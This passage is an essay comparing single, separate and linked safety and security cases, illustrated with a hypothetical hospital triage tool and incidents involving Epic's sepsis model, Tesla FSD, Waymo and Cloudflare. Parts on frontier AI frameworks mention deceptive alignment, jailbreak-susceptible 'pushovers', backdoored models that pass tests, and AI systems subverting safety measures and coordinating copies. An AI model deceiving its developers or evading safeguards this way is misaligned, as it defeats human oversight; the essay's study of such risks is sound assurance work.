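Published frameworks for frontier AI mostly support Shlegeris's claim. An influential early one, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), is about catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. The developer lists unacceptable outcomes and, for each, makes one or more of four arguments: the AI systems are unable to cause it, outside controls prevent it, the systems wouldn't cause it even if they could, or a credible AI adviser vouches for them.

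Misuse appears near the top, among the unacceptable outcomes, and again in the argument from inability. A red team lists ways users or AI systems might cause such an outcome, for example a terrorist asking a chatbot for instructions to make a bioweapon. It then designs harmless substitute tasks that anyone following such a plan would have to be able to do. If the model fails at these tasks even after extra training on them, the developer has evidence that it can't help the terrorist.

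A single case works best when the safety argument holds whatever the cause of the problem. If a model cannot help make a weapon, it makes no difference whether the request comes from a terrorist, a careless student or another AI system. A hospital could make a similar argument by having a radiologist read every scan within four hours, whichever queue it is in. Neither a worn detector nor a doctored image could then delay a patient by more than four hours. The hospital would still have to argue that the radiologists could keep up during an epidemic and that nobody could flood the system with fake scans.

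Distribution shift comes lower down, in the argument that the systems would behave well even though they could do harm. Clymer and colleagues include both ordinary and hostile shifts. "Drifters" are AI systems whose preferences change gradually the longer they run. "Pushovers" withstand the few jailbreaks that testers try but give way when users collectively put in more effort, so an increase in attackers' effort counts as a distribution shift.

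Treating ordinary change and attack as one case is mathematically reasonable, since both change the mix of inputs, but the same remedy may not work for both. Clymer and colleagues recommend staged deployment, in which a developer widens a system's use gradually and watches for trouble. If the system's behaviour drifts so that it misbehaves more often the longer it runs, the developer should see the rate climb. But a person with a good jailbreak can save it until the full release, and the early stages would look fine. Clymer and colleagues recognise that some failures may come without warning, when many systems or safeguards fail together, and they list jailbreaks among the possible causes.

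They also treat one conventional security claim separately, that outsiders won't steal the model. They place it among the assumptions about deployment, where independent auditors could test it by trying to break in. This is close to having a small security case inside the larger safety case.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives ordinary change a more prominent place. It divides one overall case into connected modules, with an ethical argument at the top, then an argument about the whole system, then arguments about the models in it. The system argument has to show that the system stays safe both within and outside its defined operating context, a requirement that would cover an influx of patients from a closed clinic. For a model with a specific purpose, such as recognising pedestrians, developers justify their data and may test how haze, contrast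 and blur affect the model. A different module, for general-purpose models, covers misuse and jailbreaks.

A doctored X-ray has no obvious place in this scheme because it is an attack, but on a model with a specific purpose. Habli and colleagues mention that tiny changes to an image can mislead a classifier, but they prefer to test with haze and blur, which are meaningful to the engineers who have to plan for them. Such tests are better suited to a worn detector than to deliberate tampering. They also write that safety has historically focused on accidental harm, and that the cyber capabilities of frontier AI strengthen the need to integrate safety and security assurance more closely.

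*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, which Habli co-wrote, criticises frontier developers for using the term "safety case" without adopting the methods behind it. An aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not just because it didn't crash in tests. The paper's example therefore follows each hazard through development, deployment and afterwards. Its top claim is that a frontier AI system doesn't lead to catastrophic impact. The two hazards it covers are the capability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals.

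Both hazards involve an adversary, human or artificial. The example covers only two of many possible hazards, so a branch about ordinary change could be added, and the period after deployment would be a natural place for it. Without such a branch, a hospital that built its triage tool on a frontier model could read the whole safety case and learn nothing about ordinary changes such as the use of portable X-ray machines. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* also notes that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate, especially in defence, despite efforts to integrate them.

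### What a single case can hide

A claim that covers both accidents and attacks needs two kinds of evidence. Suppose the hospital follows the coffee-cup method and claims that every image reaching the triage tool is a true picture of the patient's chest. Calibration records show that the detectors work, and a security audit shows that the signing keys are secret. If someone then steals a key, the audit no longer supports the claim, although the calibration records are still valid. A reader who sees all the evidence listed under one claim may not realise how much of that claim is now unsupported. Keeping benign and malicious events under separate claims, as Bloomfield and colleagues do, makes this easier to see but creates some of the duplication that Bandur and colleagues wanted to remove.

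Adding up the risks causes a similar problem. The infusion pump accidentally gives one overdose in a million infusions. If an intruder also controls the pump during one infusion in 100,000 and always causes an overdose, the total risk is about 11 in a million, of which 10 come from attack. Making the alarm ten times as reliable would prevent nine in ten of the accidental overdoses, but the total would fall only to 10.1 in a million, so the improvement would look hardly worth the money.

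The figure for intruders is also a guess. If they control the pump in only one infusion in ten million, the better alarm cuts the total from 1.1 to 0.2 in a million, which is a very good result. The manufacturer's decision about the alarm would therefore depend on a number that, according to the FDA, nobody can estimate. Two separate totals would avoid this problem, and a single case could contain both.

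A single case has an advantage when safety and security conflict. Menon and Vidalis say that the two fields use different techniques, risk assessments and cultural approaches, so integrating them is complex and can lead to conflict. For example, a security engineer might want an infusion pump to lock after three wrong passwords, while a nurse in an emergency needs to change the dose at once. With separate cases, the lock could count as a success in the security case and never appear in the safety case. With a single case, someone has to decide whether the lock or immediate access matters more, and write down the reason.

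Assuming an adversary everywhere creates a different problem. The hospital's triage tool handles about 5,200 urgent scans a year. At its original miss rate of 0.3%, it sends about 16 of them to the routine queue. If the hospital comes to use portable machines for most urgent scans, the rate rises to 1.3% and the number to about 68, with no attacker involved. A red team told to find the worst possible input might find a single doctored scan that the tool misreads every time. The hospital would want to know about that scan, but would not learn from it that 52 more patients a year were being sent to the routine queue by mistake.

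A tool that could withstand every possible input would also withstand portable machines, so someone could argue for assuming an adversary. But real defences protect against particular kinds of attack, and how far that robustness extends to ordinary change depends on the change.

Even where the danger is adversarial, the strongest opponent may not be the most likely one. In another post in the same thread, Shlegeris wrote that much of his research pessimistically assumes that AI systems constantly try to subvert the safety measures, know exactly which ones are in use, and coordinate all their copies. He added that he didn't think most of the risk from misaligned AI came from situations where all of these assumptions hold.

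## The argument for two linked cases

In co-assurance, the safety and security teams each write their own argument and follow an agreed procedure wherever one argument depends on the other. This aims to keep the evidence for safety and security apart, as separate cases do, while still making the teams settle their conflicts, as they would have to in a single case.

### Safeguards that create new risks

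The main reason to link the cases is that a safeguard against either attacks or accidents can increase the risk of the other. Suppose the signing key of one of the hospital's X-ray machines expires on a Saturday night. The triage tool rejects images without a valid signature, so it will reject a genuine scan of a collapsed lung from that machine. The patient will then wait longer for care, even though the signature check worked as its designers intended.

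A safety measure can also give attackers an opening, as in an example from Johnson's (2020) doctoral thesis on co-assurance, *Assuring Safety and Security*. Power stations use protective relays to stop a generator from connecting to the grid while the two are out of step, because the strain could damage the generator. In a test at a US government laboratory, engineers exploited a weakness called Aurora through these relays, and a 27-tonne generator jolted, smoked and exploded in less than four minutes.

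Johnson calls dangers of this kind interaction risks. A simple example is a firewall that blocks a "stop" command sent to a machine. The security team might not know about the command, and the safety team might not know about the firewall.

### The Safety-Security Assurance Framework

The Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF) is a method for finding and dealing with interaction risks. *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (Johnson and Kelly, 2019) argues that fully merged methods had not been widely adopted because they ignore how real projects run. Security teams are often much smaller than safety teams, so their members can't attend every meeting. Security engineers also keep some information secret, while safety engineers value openness, and a published safety argument can show an attacker where a system is weak. SSAF therefore lets the teams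 work separately and meet at agreed "synchronisation points".

Johnson's thesis sets out five steps and applies them to an insulin pump. In the first step, the safety and security teams agree on their goals, a dictionary of terms and when they will exchange information. The dictionary can record that "likelihood" means different things to the two teams, so that nobody compares their likelihood figures by mistake.

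The teams do the next two steps separately. Each plans its own analysis, notes what information it lacks, and builds its own argument. The safety team goes through the pump's hazards one by one. For example, it claims that the pump has adequate protection against commands to deliver too much insulin, and supports this with a fault tree. One fault in the tree is that somebody sends malicious commands. The security team draws a tree of the ways an attacker could send such commands and marks the defence against each, such as limiting physical access to the pump's wired connection.

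In the fourth step, the teams meet and link the two trees at the point they share, the malicious command. They don't need to exchange whole analyses. In the synchronisation points Johnson worked out for a European railway signalling project, the safety engineers would tell the security engineers which assets mattered most and the consequences of losing them. The security engineers would report new causes of hazards and supply evidence that their controls kept those hazards in check.

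The fifth step is to update the arguments. A security flaw in a real insulin pump, the Animas OneTouch Ping, became public in 2016. The pump received its commands unencrypted, and a nearby attacker could imitate the remote control and trigger a dose. With linked trees, an engineer can trace how a new attack like this makes malicious commands possible and so removes the support for the claim about excess insulin. The link shows which claim is in doubt but not how to respond, which might mean adding a defence or recalling the pump.

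When safety and security conflict, the teams first look for a way to remove the conflict, then for ways to reduce it, starting with the interactions that could do the most harm. For the blocked "stop" command, they might run a separate wire from the stop button to the machine, bypassing the firewall. If no such solution exists, safety and security experts have to make a trade-off and write down their reasons. SSAF has no formula for making that trade-off, although a project can decide at the start that safety takes precedence.

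The teams record the results in a short third argument alongside the two cases. Its top claim is that they have managed the interaction risks acceptably, and it can be no more reliable than their list of interactions.

### The 2025 guidance

The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a UK-based non-profit network of safety engineers, published *Through-Life Co-Assurance of System Safety & Cyber Security* in March 2025. This guidance builds on SSAF and covers how to structure a co-assurance case and maintain it from a system's first concept to its disposal. It extends a code of practice from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, which gave principles but no structure for the argument. Vankeirsbilck lists the code's 15 shared principles in *Co-assuring Security and Safety during software Development*. The first principle makes an organisation's board accountable for both safety and security,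 and the second requires the organisation to define how it governs their interaction.

The guidance helps teams decide when to talk and what to record, but it is less complete on how to weigh safety risks against security risks. According to SCSC's *Security Informed Safety Working Group* page, the group was still developing advice on these trade-offs in the summer of 2025, as well as on risks that emerge while a system is in use.

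### Locking out strangers and letting in doctors

Heart implants show how hard those trade-offs can be. A pacemaker that accepts commands from anyone is dangerous, but so is one that doesn't accept them from an emergency doctor who has never met the patient. In August 2017 the FDA advised patients with any of six models to consider a software update that closed security holes. The update dealt with a fixed unlock code, which was a security weakness but, according to Building Better Healthcare's *Patches, data and patient security*, was there to make emergency care possible.

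In *Balancing Security and Safety*, James, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) compare several ways of giving doctors emergency access. A magnet held near the chest is quick, but anyone who gets close enough can use one. An emergency password keeps strangers out, but a doctor has to find or remember a rarely used password. Authorisation by the manufacturer gives good control and a clear record, but it takes time and needs a connection. James and colleagues argue that, beyond some point, stronger identity checks always delay treatment. They deduce this from technical limits and research on people under stress, not from measurements in emergencies.

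With linked cases, the safety team would first specify what a doctor must be able to do in an emergency, and how fast. The security team could then limit emergency access to those actions. A magnet might switch the pacemaker to a fixed, safe rhythm, while any other change to its settings would still need a password. This reduces the conflict but doesn't end it, since a stranger with a magnet could still change the patient's heart rhythm. Someone has to accept that risk on the patient's behalf, and both cases should record who did.

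### Fast patches and slow revalidation

Security engineers want to install a patch as soon as it is available, but safety engineers first want to know what else it changes. The FDA explains that US law requires manufacturers of medical devices that can connect to the internet to release patches on a regular cycle, and as soon as possible if a critical vulnerability could cause uncontrolled risks. But according to ECRI's *Software Patches for Medical Devices*, an unvalidated patch can make a device faulty or useless, and can disrupt other devices that exchange information with it. Johnson and Kelly note that several major security patches can come out in less time than it takes to redo the safety analysis once.

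Suppose the triage tool's manufacturer patches a security weakness in the software that opens image files, and a full revalidation takes six weeks. The hospital has about 100 urgent scans a week. If it installs the patch immediately, and the patch alters the images enough to raise the miss rate from 0.3% to 2%, about ten more urgent scans will go to the routine queue before the revalidation is finished. If it waits, the weakness stays unpatched for six weeks, and nobody can say how likely an attack is in that time.

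The teams can make this choice much easier by agreeing on a quick test beforehand. The hospital still has the 1,000 urgent scans from its original test, and the patched tool could process them overnight. If the patch raised the miss rate to 2%, the tool would miss about 20 of them instead of the previous three, and the staff would notice. If the result is normal, the hospital could install the patch the next day and complete the slower checks afterwards, such as checking that the tool still works with the referral system. Until the patch is installed, the hospital could disconnect the tool from outside networks.

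### When to reopen each argument

The safety case needs review when the hospital or its surroundings change, such as when the tool moves to a new site, receives images from new sensors, takes data from a new supplier or gets new users. The security case needs review when somebody invents a new attack or discloses a weakness, even if nothing in the hospital has changed. The FDA therefore advises manufacturers to update their threat models and risk assessments as new threats and vulnerabilities are discovered. It also wants them to assess every version still in use, because some hospitals won't have installed the latest one.

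For ordinary change, the hospital can often set a numerical trigger for review. If the triage tool misses 0.1% of urgent scans from fixed X-ray machines and 2.1% from portable ones, its overall miss rate reaches the 1% limit when portable machines take 45% of urgent scans. The safety case could require a review when their share reaches 30%, so that the hospital has time to act. The hospital can't set a threshold like this for attacks, because one published method may defeat a defence that has held for years.

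Some changes affect only one case and others affect both. The table shows five that might happen to the triage tool.

| Change | Safety case | Security case |
|---|---|---|
| A nearby lung clinic closes, and its patients come to the hospital | Reopen | Leave closed |
| The hospital buys portable X-ray machines | Reopen | Reopen |
| The manufacturer retrains the model on scans from a new supplier | Reopen | Reopen |
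| Researchers publish a new way to doctor scans | Reopen if the security team can no longer rule out tampering | Reopen |
| The manufacturer discloses a weakness in the software that opens images | Reopen before installing the patch | Reopen at once |

The safety team handles the clinic's closure. Suppose it brings 60 more scans a week, 40 of them urgent. The urgent queue grows from about 145 scans to about 186, which is still below the 200 that radiologists can handle. However, the original test may have included few patients with badly scarred lungs, so the team needs to measure the miss rate for them. The closure does not change who can attack the tool or how, so the security case can stay as it is.

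Buying portable machines affects both cases, although it looks like another ordinary change. The safety team would reopen its case because the machines produce poorer images. The machines also need signing keys and are easier to steal than ones bolted to the floor. Without a link between the cases, the security team might not hear of the purchase until the tool starts to reject images.

After retraining, the safety team has to check whether the new model reads scans as well as the old one, while the security team has to check whether the supplier, or someone with access to the supplier's files, could have poisoned the data.

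The link should carry conclusions as well as warnings, as the new way to doctor scans shows. If the attack works only on images without signatures, the security team can confirm within a day that the safety case's assumption of no tampering still holds, and the safety team needn't do anything. If the attacker can alter a scan before the machine signs it, the assumption fails, and the safety team has to decide whether radiologists should read every scan until the security team finds a defence.

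The security team handles the disclosed weakness first, but the patch then goes to the safety team because it changes how the tool reads images. The overnight test on 1,000 scans would be the first part of the reopened safety case.

All of this depends on somebody telling the hospital about the change. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that many AI applications use a language model belonging to another company, which may update it without notice. A hospital that built its tool on such a model could unknowingly be relying on a safety case written for an earlier version. Its contract with the supplier should probably require advance notice of updates, or let the hospital stay on one version.

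### Plans for change and cases that update in use

The FDA also lets manufacturers of AI devices get some changes authorised in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will make and test them, and what benefits and risks they could bring. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. A plan for the triage tool might allow retraining every six months, as long as the new model misses no more than five of the 1,000 urgent test scans.

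Such a plan specifies in advance what evidence the safety case will need after retraining. The test in this example would add little to the security case, because a model with a backdoor would pass it. The plan needs a second condition, such as a check on where the new training scans came from. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance might not prompt anyone to add this condition. It lists algorithm changes that do not alter the software's structure or connectivity as unlikely to affect cybersecurity, and it recommends less documentation for such changes. Retraining on a new supplier's data could fit that description.

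A change control plan also covers only changes that the manufacturer makes. The lung clinic can close without anyone consulting the plan.

Some researchers want the safety case to change as the evidence does. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) proposes turning each piece of evidence into a record that software can read. The record lists the property tested, the method, the result and the conditions, and includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the exact model. If the manufacturer retrains the model, the fingerprint no longer matches, so nobody can mistake the old test for evidence about the new version. An automatic gate blocks the release of any version whose records don't meet the safety policy. Zhao built a prototype and tried it on one system, a language model that looks up documents before it answers.

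Combining the records automatically is harder than collecting them. Zhao gives the example of two models that vote on an answer and have robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6, and suggests that a conservative rule would give the pair the lower score, 0.6. But suppose each score is the share of attacked images that the model classifies correctly, and the pair is right only when both models are. If the first model fails on 20% of the images and the second fails on a different 40%, the pair gets only 40% right. A gate using this rule could approve a system that is much less robust than its combined score.

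Zhao's gate also operates when a developer releases something, so the arrival of the clinic's patients wouldn't trigger it. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes two proposals that try to cover such changes. One uses monitors to detect departures from the design assumptions while the system runs, and in the other, software modifies the argument when it detects a hazard. The triage tool could easily track the share of urgent scans that come from portable machines and alert the safety team when it reaches 30%. Letting software rewrite the argument is more doubtful, because the regulator wouldn't have approved the new version.

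### Cost, ownership and evidence

Linked cases take more work than separate ones. In an exercise with an infusion pump, Johnson compared a published list of hazards with a published list of threats and found that a single threat was linked to five hazards. With 20 such threats, the teams would have 100 links to discuss and keep up to date. Johnson also presented SSAF to 12 safety and security inspectors from Britain's nuclear regulator. Most of their comments were favourable, but they warned that SSAF could burden small projects and that it depends on how well its users communicate.

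The inspectors also found that safety cases at nuclear sites tended to have clear owners, but the person who carried out a security plan was often not the person who had written it. A link between the cases needs an owner at each end, and it isn't obvious who should settle a dispute between them. The code of practice makes the board accountable, so disputes can ultimately go there, but a hospital's board can't practically meet over every routine problem, such as an expired signing key.

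Requirements can get lost between teams even when everyone cooperates. *Managing tensions between security, safety and human factors requirements analyses* (2025), from Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory, reports a trial in which a contractor used one software tool for all three kinds of analysis to specify a small program for tracking drone deliveries. One resulting requirement, that the drone should detect false GPS signals, was sensible but had nothing to do with the tracking program. It might be lost unless someone passed it to the team responsible for the drone. Dstl recommends a formal route for passing on such requirements.

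Links also leave some gaps between the cases. SSAF connects a condition that the safety team has identified to one that the security team has identified. The family doctor's trick with referral notes may appear in neither analysis, which would leave SSAF with nothing to connect. The teams would have to set aside time at their meetings for causes that neither has taken responsibility for.

The evidence that co-assurance reduces harm is thin. Johnson hypothesised that SSAF produces a more robust argument, and the thesis states that risk reduction was not its focus. Johnson carried out most of the case studies alone and trained the independent researchers who carried out two others. None of the studies followed a project from design into use. The infusion-pump exercise found three interaction risks missing from the US guidance Johnson had used. One was that malware could prevent staff from retrieving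 patients' records, which might turn a moderate hazard into a major one. This suggests the method helps people find risks, but equally careful engineers might have found them without SSAF. Dstl wrote in November 2025 that interest in co-assurance was growing but had not yet led to useful tools and practice in UK defence.

The argument for a few links doesn't depend on these trials, because the security team will probably be the first to know when the safety case's assumption about tampering fails. The argument for maintaining 100 links is much weaker. A hospital with one security specialist could start with links covering the safety-case assumptions that only the specialist can check and the security controls that could keep a patient waiting.

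## Incidents caused by ordinary change

If ordinary change deserves its own argument, ordinary engineering evidence, such as a count of patients or a measurement of how far a camera sees in fog, should have been enough to prevent the failures that nobody intended. It probably would have prevented most of the incidents in this section. In one incident, though, the engineers spent part of the time looking for an attacker who didn't exist.

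### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic Systems sells the record-keeping software that more than half of American hospitals use. It also offers a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Epic built the first version from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals later used it.

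In 2021 Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside test of Epic's sepsis model. They compared the model's scores with patient outcomes for 38,455 stays at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen stay with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen stay without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing. Singh's team measured 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

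The model raised an alert in 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases (1,709 of 2,552). Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight of them to find one case. It also found just 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time, the group an early warning is meant to help. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings and said a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more cases, and it wouldn't change the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

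Only part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's comes from a change of patients. Singh gave two other reasons. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had recognised, at about the time they recognised it. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports later work there in which the model did no better than chance when tested only on data from before patients received any treatment or tests.

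So one of the premises was false from the first day. An engineer watching for distribution shift would not have noticed, because the model could go on copying the doctors' suspicions for years without any shift. The hospital's X-ray triage tool could have the same weakness, since it reads the referring doctor's note. If the note mentions a suspected collapsed lung, a correct answer is partly due to the doctor.

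The model's performance also depended on the patients. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison across several hospitals, which found that the model did worse in places with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses at once. A cancer centre would have faced this distribution shift from the day it switched the model on, and nobody there would have seen performance fall because the centre had no earlier performance to compare it with.

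Epic released the model in 2018, so hospitals had been using it for about three years when the Michigan results came out. The study did not measure how many patients came to harm. A safety case would have needed a test at each hospital, using labels that didn't come from billing records and only the data available before a doctor acted. Michigan did this with its existing records, which suggests that the evidence was practical to collect.

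### The rise in alerts during the pandemic

The same model also provides an example of measured change over several weeks. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted its alerts at hospitals in four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020. They aligned the data by the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

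| Days since first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7 to −1 | 10,189 | 894 | 9% |
| 0 to 6 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 to 13 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 to 20 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 to 27 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 to 34 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 35 to 41 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Part of the rise in the last column occurred because hospitals cancelled planned operations, which left fewer of the healthier patients in the beds. Three weeks before the first case, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. If only patients without alerts had left, the same 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would have made 14%. The actual figure was 21%, and the total number of alerts had gone up by 43%. Healthier patients leaving can't explain a higher total, so the remaining patients must have been scoring higher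 than before. Wong and colleagues suggest that they were sicker on average.

Many of the extra alerts may therefore have been correct. The study didn't measure accuracy, so it shows that the model's output drifted but not whether the model got worse. The extra alerts could still have overloaded a hospital's nurses, because accurate alerts take up their time too. The failed assumption was about workload, as it was when an epidemic filled the triage tool's urgent queue. Hospitals had also designed their response to an alert mainly for bacterial infections, and COVID-19 is viral.

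Nurses at the University of Michigan reported that the system was issuing too many alerts, and the hospital paused it in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient. The pause was a quick fix, but it left staff without the alerts during a pandemic. The harm in this case is also unknown.

A numerical trigger could have given some warning. In the nine weeks ending with the week of the first case, the share of patients with an alert stayed at 9% or 10%. On the combined figures, a rule to review the model at 12% would have taken effect in the week that began on day 14. A rule to review it at 1,200 alerts a day would have taken effect a week later, because the falling number of patients hid some of the change. A single hospital's figures would vary more, so it might need a looser limit. The safety case would also have needed to specify how many alerts the nurses could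 handle and what they should do once the system was off.

Measuring a gradual loss of accuracy is harder than counting alerts because it requires knowing the right answers, and a sepsis model can influence what is recorded as the right answer. An alert may prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and a blood culture, and researchers commonly use those same orders to identify patients with a suspected infection. A false alarm can then appear in the records as a correct prediction. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, call this kind of drift a widely recognised problem with no standard solution. As a partial check, they compared the rate of sepsis before and after hospitals adopted a new model and found no significant difference.

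### The second version of the sepsis model

Epic released that new model in November 2022 to replace its first version. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic trains it on local patients' data, using an international clinical definition of sepsis. Both changes address criticisms of the first version.

The 2026 validation covered 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, starting when each one switched to the new version. The old version kept running in the background, so the two could be compared directly. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across sites, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The new version was better at every site and every threshold.

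The sites still differed a good deal. The researchers worked out what threshold each would need in order to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged encounters with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 0.82 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 0.85 |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 25% | 0.90 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 0.92 |

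If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, perhaps far fewer, even though each site had fitted the model to its own patients. A safety case that used Emory's results as evidence for Michigan would therefore be unsound, even with the same software. Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to run their own tests.

The better model also helps only the hospitals that install it. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

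### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

In the Tesla case, a change to the car's sensors altered how ordinary weather could affect it. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system, so the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. In mid-2021 Tesla began to move from cameras and radar to cameras alone. Because glare, fog and dust can blind a camera, Tesla also introduced software to detect when the cameras' view is degraded and warn the driver.

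NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) gives reasons to doubt the assumption that FSD, Tesla's driver-assistance software, would warn drivers in time when its cameras were impaired. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2024 after four crashes. In March 2026 it began a more detailed engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles. It counts nine crashes so far, in which one person died and another was injured. In the crashes it reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to NHTSA also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

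The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began improving the detection software the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the improvement might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and was concerned that even the updated software might not give adequate warnings.

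The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all the relevant crashes, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. This is a problem for any safety case that includes a commitment to learn from incidents, because the company must first be able to find them.

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres a second (about 67 miles an hour) and the driver needs four seconds to look up, understand the situation and start to brake. The car covers 120 metres before it begins to slow. If fog prevents the cameras from recognising a stopped lorry until it is 80 metres away, a warning about the lorry comes too late for the driver to brake. The system therefore has to warn about the fog itself, before it detects an obstacle.

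A safety case would therefore need to establish how far the cameras can see in each kind of bad visibility, and how long the software takes to notice the problem and raise an alert. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on 2 July, asks for the greatest distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. For each condition in which the system hands back control, it also asks for the time from the first appearance of the obstruction to its detection, and from detection to the alert. Finally, it asks which conditions the system can't recognise at all. This may be the most useful question in the letter, because the software assesses the cameras from their own output and so could easily fail in the same conditions they do.

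NHTSA also requested everything connected with "Radar Saves Us", an internal Tesla document that the agency considers particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of using cameras alone. The investigation was still under way on 5 December 2026, according to the Chinese motoring column 试驾备忘录 (2026) in *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*.

Fog and low sun were part of the operational profile long before 2021. Tesla's decision to remove radar was the change that should have prompted a review of the safety argument. A hospital that bought new X-ray machines would also be choosing a change that calls for such a review.

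### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo runs taxis without drivers, so no one in the car can correct a mistake. Road crews close freeway lanes and ramps for construction, often briefly, so a lane that was safe to drive in one day may have workers in it the next. The cars were assumed to recognise closures and stay out of them.

In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis after at least 13 cases of vehicles driving into highway construction zones (ABC7 San Francisco, *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis*, 2026). Some had driven past ramp closure signs (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Waymo responded with a software update and paused its freeway service (Miller, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*, 2026).

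In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways and called its robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department said three of them had driven into construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and another had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was deliberately holding back traffic. Days later, Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem and said it was still developing a remedy.

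Five months after the first recall, Waymo still lacked a complete fix. The harm was small partly by luck, since construction zones have people on foot. With so few details, it's hard to know whether the cars failed to detect the signs or detected them but misinterpreted them.

Thirteen entries is also hard to interpret without knowing how many closures the cars encountered. The failure rate would be one in 10,000 if they encountered 130,000 closures, but one in 100 if they encountered 1,300. Waymo's published crash rates per mile don't show this, because a car can drive a long way without meeting a closed lane. A safety case for freeway driving would need the failure rate per closure, with separate figures for cones, signs, barriers and police cars, since a car might handle some of these well and others badly.

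A safety case would also need evidence about what happens after the first mistake. Waymo said that, in the November problem, a vehicle may enter a closed lane "and continue driving". A human driver who goes past the cones will usually realise within seconds and stop, or slowly leave the lane. If the cars could do the same reliably, the first mistake would matter much less. Engineers could gather this evidence without having to imagine every type of closure in advance.

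In June Waymo used both remedies in ISO 21448, improving the function and restricting where it could operate. The restriction was probably more dependable, because a car that stays off the freeway can't enter a closed freeway lane, regardless of its software. A safety case could specify such a restriction in advance, along with the number of failures that would trigger it. In November the regulator made the decision.

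### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's network carries traffic for many websites. One of its services uses a machine-learning model to score every request by how likely it is to come from a bot. A file that Cloudflare regenerates every five minutes lists the traits, called features, that the model should use. Cloudflare (2025) describes in detail what went wrong on the day of the outage.

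At 11:05 UTC, engineers made the permissions on a database more precise to help stop one user's bad query from affecting others. The change also let users see a second set of underlying tables. The program that made the feature file queried the database for a list of columns without specifying which set of tables to use, because only one had been visible before. The query now returned duplicates, which the program put in the file.

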